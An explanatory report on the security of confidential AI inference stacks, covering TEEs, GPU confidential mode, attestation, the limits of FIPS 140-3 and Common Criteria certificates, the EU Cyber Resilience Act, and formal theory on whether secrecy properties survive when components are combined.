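# Security of AI deployment stacks built from individually certified components

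## What a confidential AI deployment consists of

Confidential computing is a set of hardware and software techniques for processing data on a machine whose operator should not be able to read it. AI companies use it to run language models on prompts that customers want to keep private, and to run models on machines they do not own without revealing the weights, the learned parameters that account for most of a developer's investment. In such a service, different companies supply the processor, the graphics processor (GPU), the operating system and the model, and each vouches mainly for its own part.

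Disk encryption protects stored data, and Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure web connections, protects data on the network. Neither protects a prompt while a model is processing it, because the prompt is then in memory as plaintext (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Model Vault is a service in which the Canadian company Cohere runs models for one customer at a time. Cohere now promises that neither it nor the cloud provider can see the customer's data. Without such protection, who can read the data depends on who controls the machine. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for confidential model serving, describes two cases. A provider with its own cloud controls the hardware and software and can read everything. If the provider rents a virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares a physical one with others), the cloud company can examine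 that machine's memory or analyse its traffic.

### The parts and their suppliers

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. Intel's early version, SGX, isolated single processes. It spread slowly because it was hard to program for, ran a limited range of software and slowed programs down, according to *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026). Its successors, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, isolate a whole virtual machine, including its operating system and unmodified applications, which is then called a confidential virtual machine, or confidential VM. The hypervisor, the program that creates and schedules virtual machines, can still start and stop a confidential VM but should be able to read only ciphertext from its memory.

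NVIDIA extended the idea to GPUs with the H100 and released the feature, GPU confidential computing, for early access in July 2023. In this mode, the GPU blocks the host from protected GPU memory and exchanges only encrypted data with the confidential VM. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security study of the H100, stresses that the GPU must be paired with a confidential VM on an Intel or AMD processor. That VM holds the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU and has full power to configure the GPU, so anyone who breaks into the VM has also broken the GPU's protection.

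The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Schambach's group built and benchmarked a complete system that served Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model, and its parts list gives an idea of how many suppliers a TCB can involve.

| Part | In the system of Schambach and colleagues | Supplier | In the TCB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host operating system | Ubuntu 25.04 | Canonical | No |
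| Hypervisor | QEMU 9.2.1 | QEMU project | No |
| Processor with TEE | Xeon 6900 series with TDX | Intel | Yes |
| Guest operating system, inside the confidential VM | Ubuntu 24.04.1 with an added kernel module | Canonical, Scontain | Yes |
| GPU with its firmware and driver | H200 NVL | NVIDIA | Yes |
| Model-serving software | Triton 25.01 in a Docker container | NVIDIA, Docker | Yes |
| Attestation and key service | Trustee and SCONE | Confidential Containers project, Scontain | Yes |

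The components vary by deployment. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* is a reference design for companies that run models on their own premises. It adds Kubernetes, which distributes containers (packaged applications) over many machines, and Kata Containers, which runs each group of containers in its own small virtual machine. It also replaces the general-purpose guest operating system with a minimal one, so that an attacker has less software to exploit.

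### What happens before the first prompt

A customer cannot look inside a remote server, so the server has to provide signed proof of what it is running, called attestation. The usual vocabulary comes from *RFC 9334*, an architecture document from the IETF, the internet's main standards body. A device (the "attester") produces evidence about itself. A verifier checks the evidence against a policy and issues a result. A relying party acts on that result. For example, a healthcare system might refuse to send patient records to a machine that is not known to be in a good state. In an AI service, the relying party may be a client with a prompt to send, or a key service that holds the decryption key for the model's weights.

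Most of the evidence consists of measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of loaded components. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone changes the component. The verifier compares each measurement with a reference value, the hash of the approved version. In NVIDIA's reference design, the weights arrive encrypted, and an agent inside the confidential VM gathers the evidence and sends it out. A key broker releases the decryption key into protected memory only after the check succeeds. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a check that covers both the GPU's report and the processor's measurements and typically happens once, at startup. A prompt that arrives a week later then depends on the result from startup.

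A match shows that the expected software is running on genuine hardware, but not whether that software is any good. Quality is judged through certification, in which an evaluator examines the product and issues a certificate.

### One prompt, there and back

Suppose a hospital employee asks a model to summarise a patient's notes. The text starts in plaintext on the employee's computer, in client software that the hospital or the model provider wrote, and anyone who controls that computer can read it. The client encrypts the text with TLS and sends it over the network. Network carriers can see the ciphertext and that someone has opened a connection.

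The patient's notes must stay encrypted until they are inside the confidential VM. Many web services end the TLS connection at a load balancer, a machine that distributes requests among servers. If the load balancer is outside the TEE, its operator receives the notes in plaintext before they reach the protected hardware. NVIDIA leaves it to whoever builds the application to prevent this, since its reference design doesn't cover network connections between applications.

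At the server, the network card cannot reach the confidential VM's private memory, so it writes the still-encrypted packets to shared memory. The hypervisor can copy or delete them there but can extract little information from them. Software in the confidential VM fetches the packets and removes the TLS encryption, so the notes are in plaintext for the first time since they left the hospital. The processor encrypts the VM's private memory with a key unique to that VM, so the host can read only ciphertext there.

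That encryption does not protect the notes from the guest operating system or from any process inside the VM with enough privileges. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator at the cloud company can also read them, which many customers would not expect. An ordinary management command, *kubectl exec*, gives the administrator what amounts to full control inside the confidential VM. They propose releasing secrets only to an application that has itself passed attestation, and disabling memory dumps in the guest operating system. A plain confidential VM has neither measure by default, so the claim that "the cloud provider cannot read the data" may be true of the provider's hypervisor but false of its orchestration layer.

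The next component is the model-serving software, such as Triton or vLLM. It splits the text into tokens (the numbered word fragments that a language model works on), groups requests into batches and schedules them on the GPU. It must handle each prompt in plaintext to do this, and the hardware would not stop it from writing prompts to a log file. This is presumably why Cohere plans to publish its full serving stack. According to Kerner, outside auditors could then check that the code does not log, export or leak data.

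The GPU cannot read the confidential VM's private memory either, so NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the VM, encrypts the data and puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer in shared memory outside the protected area. The driver and the GPU agree on the encryption keys at startup under the SPDM standard. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA's original white paper, calls the staging area a bounce buffer and describes how the GPU copies the ciphertext into its own memory over PCIe, the link between the processor and its expansion cards, then decrypts and processes it. The host can watch both the buffer and the link, but the encryption, AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, hides the content and lets the receiver detect alterations.

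The notes are plaintext again in GPU memory. Gu and colleagues explain that this is unavoidable because a GPU computes on the data and needs it in readable form, whereas a network card only passes it along. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a performance study, notes that the H100 does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the GPU chip. The memory's protection consists of hardware blocks on outside access and the difficulty of getting a probe into the package. The study also found that NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, was unprotected on the H100, so a model spread over several GPUs had to send its traffic through the host in encrypted form. NVIDIA now offers confidential mode with NVLink encryption across up to eight GPUs of its newer Blackwell generation.

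The answer returns by the same route. The GPU encrypts its output, places it in the staging buffer and signals the VM. The driver decrypts the output, the serving software converts the tokens to text, and the TLS connection carries the text to the hospital. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, so producing one summary involves many transfers across the boundary between GPU and VM.

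### Whom the design treats as an attacker

A threat model defines which attackers and attacks a design is meant to withstand. The usual threat model for confidential AI deployments treats the machine's operator as hostile. In Gu and colleagues' version, the attacker can control the host's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor, and can read the host's memory. The attacker can also tamper with traffic between the processor and GPU, load different firmware onto the GPU, move a GPU from one confidential VM to another, or remove it from the server.

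Denial of service is out of scope for nearly all confidential AI deployments, because encryption can't stop an operator from switching the machine off. The security guarantees cover secrecy and integrity, so a customer who also needs the service to stay up must get that assurance from a contract.

Suppliers differ on which physical attacks they claim to withstand. Nertney claims protection against basic physical attacks but not sophisticated ones. His example of a basic attack is an interposer, a device that someone inserts between two components to record the data passing between them. He says an interposer on PCIe or the main memory bus should yield no usable data, but NVIDIA can't ensure this for main memory by itself, because Intel or AMD provides the protection for the VM's main memory. Gu's group excludes attackers who open the chip package to probe the wiring inside. Schambach's group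 says its system should withstand memory probing, without separating main memory from GPU memory, but excludes side channels, which reveal secrets through indirect signs such as timing. If one supplier excludes an attack, the finished service remains vulnerable to it unless another part blocks it.

The protection has limits even within its scope. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, judges the technology a useful but partial defence. The hardware can stop a privileged operator from reading or altering sensitive data in ways that software alone cannot, but it doesn't remove flaws in the application itself, as NVIDIA also acknowledges in its reference design.

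### Three parties who do not trust each other

NVIDIA describes the parties to a confidential AI deployment as distrusting one another. The model owner fears that whoever runs the hardware will copy the weights. The infrastructure operator fears that a tenant's workload contains malicious code that could break out into the host. The data owner fears that the operator will look at the data during processing and that the model owner will misuse or leak it.

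The same protections do not serve every party equally. A confidential VM shields the weights and the data from the operator, but it also prevents an operator from inspecting the tenant's workload. The data owner is in the weakest position when the model owner supplies the software inside the VM, because the hardware then protects the data in an environment running software that the data owner did not supply. A key broker that works for the model owner will check that the weights go to approved software. That check does not establish whether the software handles the data properly, so a data owner such as a hospital needs its own way to verify how the software treats its notes.

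The roles also combine differently from case to case. If the hospital runs a licensed model on its own servers, it is both data owner and operator, and the model owner is the one who needs protection. Cohere owns its models and runs the service, so its customers want protection from Cohere as well as from the cloud company that hosts it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has to protect both its customers' data and its own model weights. It describes confidential inference as a way to show that data is readable only within servers that can be verified as trustworthy, and gives the security of its weights as one of two main reasons for adopting it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, covers the design principles and risks.

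### How much the experts expect of it

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) asked 14 AI security specialists from industry, government and civil society to rate projects by importance. Confidential computing came fourth. Formal verification of security properties, which means mathematically proving that a system follows a stated rule under all conditions, came ninth. The main argument for confidential computing is that a company must decrypt its model weights to use them, and guarding the data centre's perimeter does not remove that exposure. Customers in regulated industries also increasingly ask for proof that the provider's own staff cannot see their data.

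The organisers converted ratings from 1 to 5 into a steep scale from −10 to 100. On that scale, confidential computing averaged 42.73, formal verification 35.20 and the winner, a national deterrence strategy, 46.89. Raters agreed unusually closely about confidential computing, with a standard deviation of 0.52 on the original scale, against an average of 0.89 across all 68 projects. But it had the lowest cost-effectiveness score on the shortlist, 0.02, because the formula divides importance by the effort required and by the number of existing efforts plus one. Under formal verification, participants rated proof that an AI system cannot take specific actions, such as copying itself out. The chapter added the wider case for verified hypervisors and networks.

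The ranking is the opinion of a small group that the organisers recruited largely through professional networks, and some authors have a stake in the field. Irregular, which co-designed the exercise, sells security assessments and co-wrote Anthropic's white paper under its former name, Pattern Labs. Another author co-founded a company whose products match the recommendations on formal verification. RAND, the research institute that ran the project with Irregular, had independent reviewers look for bias. The ranking is decent evidence that informed people consider the technology important, but it doesn't show that present deployments are secure.

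Gekker and colleagues observe that the field lacks common attestation standards for checking that different TEEs, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and the H100's confidential mode, are secure and work as intended. They also want verified interfaces, so that an engineer could understand one component from the specified interfaces alone, and they note that most current environments do not enforce this. If they did, one could check the processor, the GPU and the software separately and combine the results. Currently, each supplier's assurance depends on assumptions about parts that other companies built, so it may not carry over to the assembled system.

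## What a component certificate covers

A certificate applies to one version of one product. The two schemes that matter most for the parts of a confidential AI deployment are FIPS 140-3, which covers cryptography, and the Common Criteria, which can cover almost any IT product. Both define the exact boundaries of what was evaluated, and much of a deployment lies outside those boundaries.

### The cryptographic module in FIPS 140-3

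FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, which are the hardware, firmware or software that encrypts, signs and generates random numbers. The US standards institute NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the validation programme. A vendor hires an accredited laboratory to test its module, and the programme reviews the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. Vendors seek validation mainly because US federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive data. NIST (2025) notes on its certificates that the certification mark does not imply endorsement of the product.

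Each module has a cryptographic boundary that defines which components belong to the module. The vendor publishes a security policy that describes the boundary and the rules for operating the module. The standard has four levels. Level 1 requires correctly implemented algorithms but little physical protection, and Level 2 adds role-based operator authentication and visible evidence of tampering. A module receives ratings in several areas, and its overall level is the lowest of them.

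The certified boundary can be much smaller than the product a customer buys. AMD's security policy (2025) for its "Turin" generation of EPYC server processors covers a module that is part of the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor inside the EPYC package. The module consists mainly of an ARM core, random-number hardware, a cryptographic coprocessor, a security block and some fuses, plus two pieces of firmware. The main processor cores, where a confidential VM runs, are outside the boundary. The policy does not mention SEV-SNP, the feature an AI customer would rely on.

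The validation is still useful because the laboratory checks for faults, such as predictable random numbers or errors in the signing algorithm, that might let an attacker guess keys or forge attestation evidence. Firmware security is rated Level 3, though the module as a whole is rated Level 1. But validating the processor under FIPS does not validate the confidential VMs that run on it.

### What AMD's module leaves to other components

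The module's guarantees are of little use to an AI customer unless other parties meet the many conditions in AMD's policy. The table compares these conditions with a deployment like the one that served the hospital's prompt.

| What the policy leaves out | Who would have to supply it | Does another component meet the need? |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication of callers | AMD's other firmware on the secure processor | Partly: AMD signs its firmware, but this validation does not cover the callers |
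| Encryption of keys that callers pass in | The rest of the processor package | Partly: the package hides the keys from outside, but firmware inside must also protect them |
| Encryption of the confidential VM's main memory | AMD's memory controllers | Yes, but no certificate for this function turned up |
| Protocols for agreeing keys with other parties | The guest's TLS library, and the GPU and its driver | Yes |
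| Defences against side channels | The processor design and the software in the VM | Only in part, and many suppliers exclude these attacks |
| Inspection of the packaging on delivery | Whoever receives the processor | No, if the recipient is the cloud provider |

The module has a single role, the "Crypto Officer", and does not authenticate whoever acts in it, which is normal for Level 1. It will therefore sign or decrypt for any firmware that can reach its interface. The SEV-SNP firmware also runs on the secure processor, so a flaw in that firmware could let an attacker misuse the module even when the module works exactly as validated.

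Similarly, NIST's *Certificate #4941* (2025), for the module in AMD's previous "Genoa" generation, carries a caveat that it gives no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside the module, or of keys established using them. AES works correctly even with a guessable key, so the caller has to make sure the key is hard to guess.

The last row of the table conflicts with the threat model of confidential computing. To detect tampering during delivery, AMD tells the user to verify that the processor's tray is strapped and vacuum-sealed in its moisture barrier bag. In a cloud deployment, that user is the operator, whom the AI customer is not supposed to have to trust. The hospital never sees the processor, so it cannot check the packaging itself.

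AMD also classes one function for measuring memory as non-approved because it starts the SHA-384 hash from a non-standard initial value. This classification places the function outside the approved services but does not imply that it is insecure. AMD doesn't connect the function to SEV-SNP's attestation reports, so it is unclear from the policy alone whether those reports depend on it.

### The target of evaluation in the Common Criteria

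The Common Criteria, whose current edition is CC:2022, is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The part of a product that the evaluator examines is called the target of evaluation. The vendor defines it in a document called the security target, which also lists the threats it should counter, the security functions the vendor claims for it, and the assumptions about its surroundings.

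Evaluators accept those assumptions without testing them. The US protection profile for general-purpose operating systems (a template from which vendors write security targets) assumes that the operating system runs on a trustworthy platform and that its administrator is not hostile. A hospital running such a system on its own servers can probably accept both assumptions. In a rented confidential VM, TDX or SEV-SNP has to supply the trustworthy platform. The assumption about the administrator may fail, because the cloud company's Kubernetes administrator can take control inside the VM. The operating system's certificate would remain valid even if that assumption were false.

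An evaluation assurance level, or EAL, indicates how thoroughly a product was evaluated. ISO (2022) describes the levels in ISO/IEC 15408 as predefined packages of assurance requirements, ranging from EAL1, which rests mostly on functional testing, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. A higher level means there is more evidence for the vendor's claims, but the claims may still be narrow. An EAL5 product with a narrow security target may therefore protect an AI customer less than an EAL2 product with a broad one.

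### Rules for combining certified products

The smart-card industry had to evaluate composed products early. One company makes the chip, another writes the card's operating system or application, and a bank or passport office wants assurance about the finished card. Under composite evaluation, a laboratory first evaluates the chip, then passes a special version of its technical report to the laboratory that evaluates the software on that chip. The second laboratory reuses the chip results and checks whether the two security targets are compatible and whether the software developer followed the chip maker's security guidance. It then tests and attacks the combined card.

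This works because the chip maker cooperates. Its report contains sensitive details about attacks on the chip, and the laboratories exchange them under confidentiality rules. The companies also know from the start that someone will build on the chip, so the chip's guidance can state what the software has to do.

The Common Criteria has a separate class of requirements, called ACO (for "composition"), for independently evaluated products that are later combined. One product, the dependent component, uses services of another, the base component. The developer has to document what the dependent component needs from the base, and the evaluator compares this with what the base's evaluation covered. For example, if a key service relies on a processor function that the processor's evaluator never examined, the comparison should expose the gap, even if both products have valid certificates. The evaluator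 also tests the combination and looks for vulnerabilities that arise from it.

The results come in three composed assurance packages, CAP-A to CAP-C. The Common Criteria labels CAP-A "structurally composed". CAP-B and CAP-C require more design information and testing. Even CAP-C covers only attackers with "enhanced-basic" attack potential, the second-lowest of the criteria's four levels of attacker skill, knowledge and resources.

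Even if two products have each passed a demanding evaluation, ACO limits the composed result to CAP-C because the evaluator has limited information about the base product. The base product's developer may be a different company with no reason to hand over its source code, design documents or test results, so ACO works with a description of the interfaces and limited design information. An evaluator who doesn't know how the base works internally cannot look for the attacks that a well-informed adversary would try. The next section covers the mathematical conditions under which a property of the components would carry over to the composed system.

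CC:2022 kept the seven assurance levels and the composed packages. According to *CC 2022 Transition* (2023), a summary by the testing laboratory atsec, it also added COMP, a package for composite products that brings the smart-card approach into the general standard. The summary defines layered composition as an arrangement in which the dependent component uses the base's functions without modifying the base, and the base does not depend on that component.

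A guest operating system on a processor fits that pattern fairly well, but a confidential VM and a GPU fit it badly. The VM configures the GPU, so the GPU is hardly an independent base, yet the VM also relies on the GPU to keep its data secret. CC:2022 describes arrangements other than layers, including components that interact as peers, and an evaluator would probably have to start with those.

ISO's (2022) guide to the new series describes two other changes that could help, though neither makes suppliers share their evidence. Modular protection profiles let an evaluator assemble requirements from reusable pieces. Multi-assurance evaluation allows different assurance for different parts of one product, so an evaluator could examine the code that releases a model's decryption key more closely than the code that displays a status page.

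### Certificates held in 2026

AMD has the clearest certification record. Its Genoa certificate is active at Level 1 until 14 January 2030, with tests on seven EPYC models. The Turin policy also gives an overall Level 1 but names only one tested model, the EPYC 9B45. Both cover the cryptographic module described above, and we found no certificate for SEV-SNP as a whole.

NVIDIA's H100 has a Level 2 FIPS validation, certificate 5446, according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. Corsec is a consultancy that worked with NVIDIA on the validation, so it is well informed but has an interest in the news. Sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, an independent copy of official certification data, supports the announcement by showing an H100 entry among modules under test. The announcement is undated, but sec-certs' *Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 Kernel Cryptographic API* (2026) dates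 certificate 5445 to 28 July 2026, so NVIDIA's certificate is probably from about the same time.

Corsec's headline names the whole GPU, but AMD's example shows why the headline alone does not establish what the module contains. Corsec does not specify the module's boundary, so it is unclear whether the validation covers the hardware blocks that keep the host out of GPU memory. Confidential mode depends on those blocks as much as on encryption.

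No certificate for Intel TDX turned up, and the closest candidates would be modules in preparation. NIST's *IUT List* (2026) contains modules that laboratories are testing, and its *Modules In Process List* (2026) contains those whose reports have reached the programme. In the November 2026 editions, Intel's entries include crypto modules for its Arrow Lake, Lunar Lake and Panther Lake personal computer processors, and several storage and encryption engines, but none is named after TDX. A missing entry is weak evidence that no certificate exists, because the lists hide some entries (10 of 183 on one and 1 of 226 on the other) and neither includes certificates already issued.

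NVIDIA's newer hardware illustrates the same problem. The sec-certs *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026) shows that a cryptographic module for Vera, NVIDIA's new server processor, entered review on 16 September 2026. By 20 November, it was no longer on the visible part of NIST's list. NIST may have finished the review, NVIDIA may have withdrawn the module, or its entry may be hidden.

| Part of the deployment | Certificate | What remains outside or unknown |
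|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | None found | The whole feature |
| AMD SEV-SNP | None found for the feature; FIPS 140-3 Level 1 for the Genoa cryptographic module, and a Level 1 policy for Turin | Memory encryption, SEV-SNP firmware |
| NVIDIA H100 | FIPS 140-3 Level 2, number 5446 | Module boundary, firmware version |
| NVIDIA H200 and Blackwell GPUs | None found | The whole confidential mode |
| Guest operating system | FIPS 140-3 Level 1 for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9's kernel cryptography; two Ubuntu 24.04 modules in review | Everything except cryptography |
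| vLLM and Triton | None found | The whole serving program |
| Processor, GPU and software together | None found | The combination |

The Ubuntu row matters because Schambach and colleagues used Ubuntu 24.04 as the guest system in their test deployment. On 20 November, NIST was still reviewing modules for Ubuntu's OpenSSL and Libgcrypt libraries. Even if both modules were certified, the review would cover how those libraries encrypt and sign, not the serving software.

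The nearest match under the Common Criteria is NVIDIA's virtualisation software for cars. sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* lists assurance requirements that correspond to EAL4, a fairly thorough level of evaluation, with an added requirement for handling reported flaws. The certificate does not apply to NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs.

### What a firmware patch does to a certificate

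According to NIST (2026), vendors may label a product as complying with FIPS 140 only as long as it "continues to use the validated version" of the module. The Genoa certificate names a single firmware version. If AMD fixes a flaw inside the boundary, the fixed firmware is a different version, which the certificate does not cover until the programme accepts the change.

The programme has a shorter route for fixes to publicly known vulnerabilities, so a patch does not always require a new full validation. Full validation takes 18 to 30 months, according to *FIPS 140-3*, a guide by the vendor Keyfactor. One SK hynix storage module on NIST's November 2026 list had been pending review since August 2025. Keyfactor also states that new US federal purchases require an active FIPS 140-3 certificate after 21 September 2026. An operator with federal customers may then have to choose between validated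 firmware with a known flaw and patched firmware without a certificate, though the patched firmware is usually the better choice for protecting data.

NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* give minimum versions for confidential mode on the H100, such as firmware 1.8.0 and version 2.5.0 of the local GPU verifier, whereas a certificate names exact versions. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that systems on firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier. This restriction is sensible because it stops attackers from reinstalling firmware with a known vulnerability. But if the H100's certificate names one of those earlier versions, an operator who has updated cannot return to the certified version.

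Common Criteria certificates also apply to a specific version. After changing the product, the vendor submits an analysis of the change's effects. If the effects on security are minor, the certification body can extend the certificate to the new version. Otherwise, the vendor needs a new evaluation. The flaw-handling requirement in the DRIVE OS evaluation covers the vendor's procedure for dealing with reported flaws and does not approve future patches in advance.

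Combining products makes this harder. A composite certificate lists the version of the base product, so if that base is a chip, patching it can force a review of everything certified on top of it. In an AI deployment, the processor maker, the operating system's supplier and NVIDIA all issue updates on their own schedules. Even if someone certified the complete combination, operators might run it unchanged for only a few weeks. Verifiers would also need new reference values after each update.

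### The integrator's duty under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, handles composition by holding the manufacturer legally responsible. It applies to products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026.

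Article 13 requires a manufacturer to exercise due diligence when it integrates third-party components, so that they do not compromise the security of its product. This includes free and open-source components, such as vLLM in a server appliance. The act's recitals suggest suitable checks, depending on the risk: whether the component carries the EU's CE mark, whether it receives regular security updates, whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it, and whether it needs further tests. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component and fix the problem in its own product. It must also keep a software bill of materials, a list of the product's software components that covers at least the top-level dependencies.

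A company that sells a server with an AMD processor, an NVIDIA GPU and serving software would therefore be responsible for the finished product. It could not rely on AMD's certificate alone, because the act's security requirements apply to the whole product and the manufacturer has to assess its risks. The act therefore covers more than FIPS 140-3, which doesn't cover anything outside the module's boundary. But the due diligence the act requires is less strict than a composite evaluation. Manufacturers may assess their own compliance for many products, although the act sets stricter procedures for some categories, including hypervisors and container runtimes.

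The act also has a gap that affects hosted AI. It covers remote processing that a manufacturer provides as a necessary part of its product, such as the server behind a phone app. A standalone model service that customers reach over the internet is generally not a product under the act, and the EU's NIS2 directive regulates cloud providers separately. If Cohere rents confidential VMs and sells access to a model, the makers of the processor, the GPU and the packaged software each have duties for what they sell, but the act may not make anyone the manufacturer of the assembled service.

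## When security properties survive composition

Even if one company took responsibility for an assembled AI service, it would still need a way to infer the security of the whole from what it knows about the parts. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1980s, at first for military systems that handle information at several levels of classification. Only some security properties carry over from components to the system, and it can be hard to tell which ones do from the property alone.

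### Noninterference

Some systems have "high" users, who may see secrets, and "low" users, who may not. Goguen and Meseguer proposed a test for whether such a system keeps the secrets from the low users. The system has the property called noninterference if deleting the high inputs from any input sequence never changes the low users' outputs. In symbols, low(*w*) = low(purge(*w*)) for every input sequence *w*, where purge deletes the high inputs and low gives the low part of the output. In an AI service, a hospital's prompts would be high inputs, and everything the cloud operator can observe would be low output.

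This definition only makes sense for a deterministic system, in which the inputs fix the outputs. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) therefore starts from a more general property, Sutherland's deducibility security. It requires that nothing a low user sees can rule out any possible sequence of high inputs. Daryl McCullough, a co-author of the Romulus report, showed that connecting two systems can destroy properties of this kind.

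The report's example uses two machines, here called Left and Right. Left exchanges any number of high messages, sends a low "stop" message, and then tells low users whether the number of high messages before the stop was odd or even. Right does the same, except that it receives the stop message instead of sending it. Each machine is secure on its own because it can generate high messages itself, and one extra message switches the announcement between odd and even. The announcement therefore reveals nothing about how many messages the high users sent.

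When the machines are connected, each one's high outputs become the other's high inputs, and Left's stop message goes to Right. If *n* high messages pass between the machines before the stop, while outside users send *a* high messages to Left and *b* to Right, then Left announces the parity of *n* + *a* and Right the parity of *n* + *b*. The announcements differ exactly when *a* + *b* is odd, so a low user who sees one "odd" and one "even" knows that some high user has sent something. The unpredictable *n* hid the high inputs when each machine ran alone, but it is the same number on both sides, so it cancels out.

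The problem arises because Right reacts differently to a high message followed by "stop" than to "stop" alone. McCullough proposed a stronger property, restrictiveness, to fix this. Two states of a machine are equivalent if they differ only in high information. In a restrictive machine, equivalent inputs take equivalent states to equivalent states, and any output possible from one state has a counterpart from any equivalent state that looks the same to low users. McCullough (1990) showed in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* that connecting restrictive systems produces another restrictive system. Roughly, if Left sends a low message to Right, Left could have sent the same message from any equivalent state. Right receives the same low input either way, so its resulting states are also equivalent. The theorem applies only to machines that accept every input in every state, and many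 real components do not.

### Why feedback causes trouble

McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving*, works out more generally which properties survive which connections. He distinguishes systems that run side by side without exchanging anything, cascades (where one system's output feeds the next) and feedback (where the second system also sends data back to the first). All four properties in the table survive when the systems run side by side. The other columns assume that both systems have the same property.

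| Property | What must be possible | Survives a cascade? | Survives feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any high history together with any low history | Yes | Yes |
| Noninference | Any low history with all high activity removed | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized noninterference | Any high inputs with any low history, if high outputs may change | Yes | Not in general |
| Generalized noninference | Any low history with high inputs removed, if high outputs may change | Yes | Not in general |

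Each of these properties requires that if two histories of the system are possible, some mixture of them is too. In a cascade, the second system only has to accept what the first one sends, but in a loop, each system has to accept what the other sends at every step. This eliminates many histories, possibly including the required mixture. Separability avoids the problem but applies only where low activity never affects high activity, which rules out, for example, an audit file that records low events and goes to a high user.

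McLean also gives an example in which the size of the leak can be calculated. Two components handle high messages, and when a low "cancel" command arrives, a component with no message in progress reports "nothing to cancel" half of the time. Suppose each component is fast enough that, when it runs alone, it always finishes its messages before the command arrives. Its report then carries no information about the high messages. If the components are joined in a loop, a high message passes back and forth between them, so one is always busy and they can never both report "nothing to cancel". Without high messages, both do so 25% of the time. A malicious program on the high side can use this difference to send data to a low user at about 0.17 bits per symbol, according to McLean (the exact figure for these probabilities is closer to 0.16).

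Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved that noninterference survives composition without feedback and gave a method of composition that preserves it with feedback. A confidential VM and a GPU send data to each other, so an integrator can't rely on the proof for composition without feedback.

Even without composition, a supplier's implementation of a secure design can be insecure, although it never does anything the design forbids. For example, a specification that permits every possible behaviour satisfies the requirement that any low behaviour can accompany any high behaviour. A program that copies each high input to a low output also stays within that specification, but it leaks every high input.

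An integrator also learns little from the word "noninterference" without its definition. *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, by Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues, compares the definitions behind a range of formally verified systems and finds that they are distinct, often with small variations that complicate their security implications. If two suppliers both truthfully claimed noninterference, an integrator would still have to read both definitions before combining the claims.

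### Assumptions and guarantees

Most components in a deployment have no proof of noninterference, but their documentation does contain promises with conditions attached. The standard way to reason about those is the assume-guarantee rule. Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, state it for components 1 to *n* operating in an outside environment. Write Aᵢ for what component *i* assumes about its surroundings, Gᵢ for what it guarantees, E for what the outside environment provides and G for the property wanted of the whole system. The rule has three conditions:

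1. Each component *i* guarantees Gᵢ whenever its surroundings satisfy Aᵢ.
2. Every Aᵢ follows from E and the guarantees G₁ to Gₙ.
3. G follows from G₁ to Gₙ.

If the conditions hold and the reasoning isn't unsoundly circular, the system guarantees G whenever the environment satisfies E. A supplier can establish condition 1 for its own product. Condition 2 is the one that fails at component boundaries, because checking it requires every component's assumptions and guarantees at once. The Common Criteria's composition class requires an evaluator to perform a version of this check.

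Abadi and Lamport stress that an assumption is not a constraint. A specification may assume that a user never presses two keys at the same time, but the system cannot stop the user from pressing both. If that happens, the system may do anything without violating its specification. AMD's instruction to inspect the processor's packaging works the same way. If nobody inspects it, the security policy remains correct but no longer protects anyone.

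The circularity comes from components that depend on each other. Suppose machine 1 never sends a "1" as long as it never receives a "2", and machine 2 never sends a "2" as long as it never receives a "1". Each guarantee supplies the other's assumption. It is still sound to conclude that neither number is ever sent, because one of the machines would have to violate its guarantee first, and at that moment its own assumption would still hold. The same reasoning fails if "never" is replaced with "eventually", so that each machine guarantees to send its number if it eventually receives the other's. Two machines that wait for each other forever satisfy both specifications without sending either number.

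Statements that something bad never happens are safety properties, and statements that something good eventually happens are liveness properties. Abadi and Lamport's theorem requires the assumptions to be safety properties, though the guarantees may include liveness. Abadi and Plotkin, in *A Logical View of Composition*, add that the guarantees must restrict separate processes. Otherwise, two components could each guarantee the same property on the assumption that the other guarantees it, and neither would be responsible for it.

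This theorem does not directly cover the secrecy properties discussed above. McLean points out that such properties are about the whole set of possible executions, which places them outside Abadi and Lamport's framework. For example, an auditor can tell from a single log that a program once wrote plaintext to disk, but not that a different secret would have produced the same log. So although an unmet assumption is enough to undermine a security claim, meeting every assumption does not by itself prove that the system keeps secrets.

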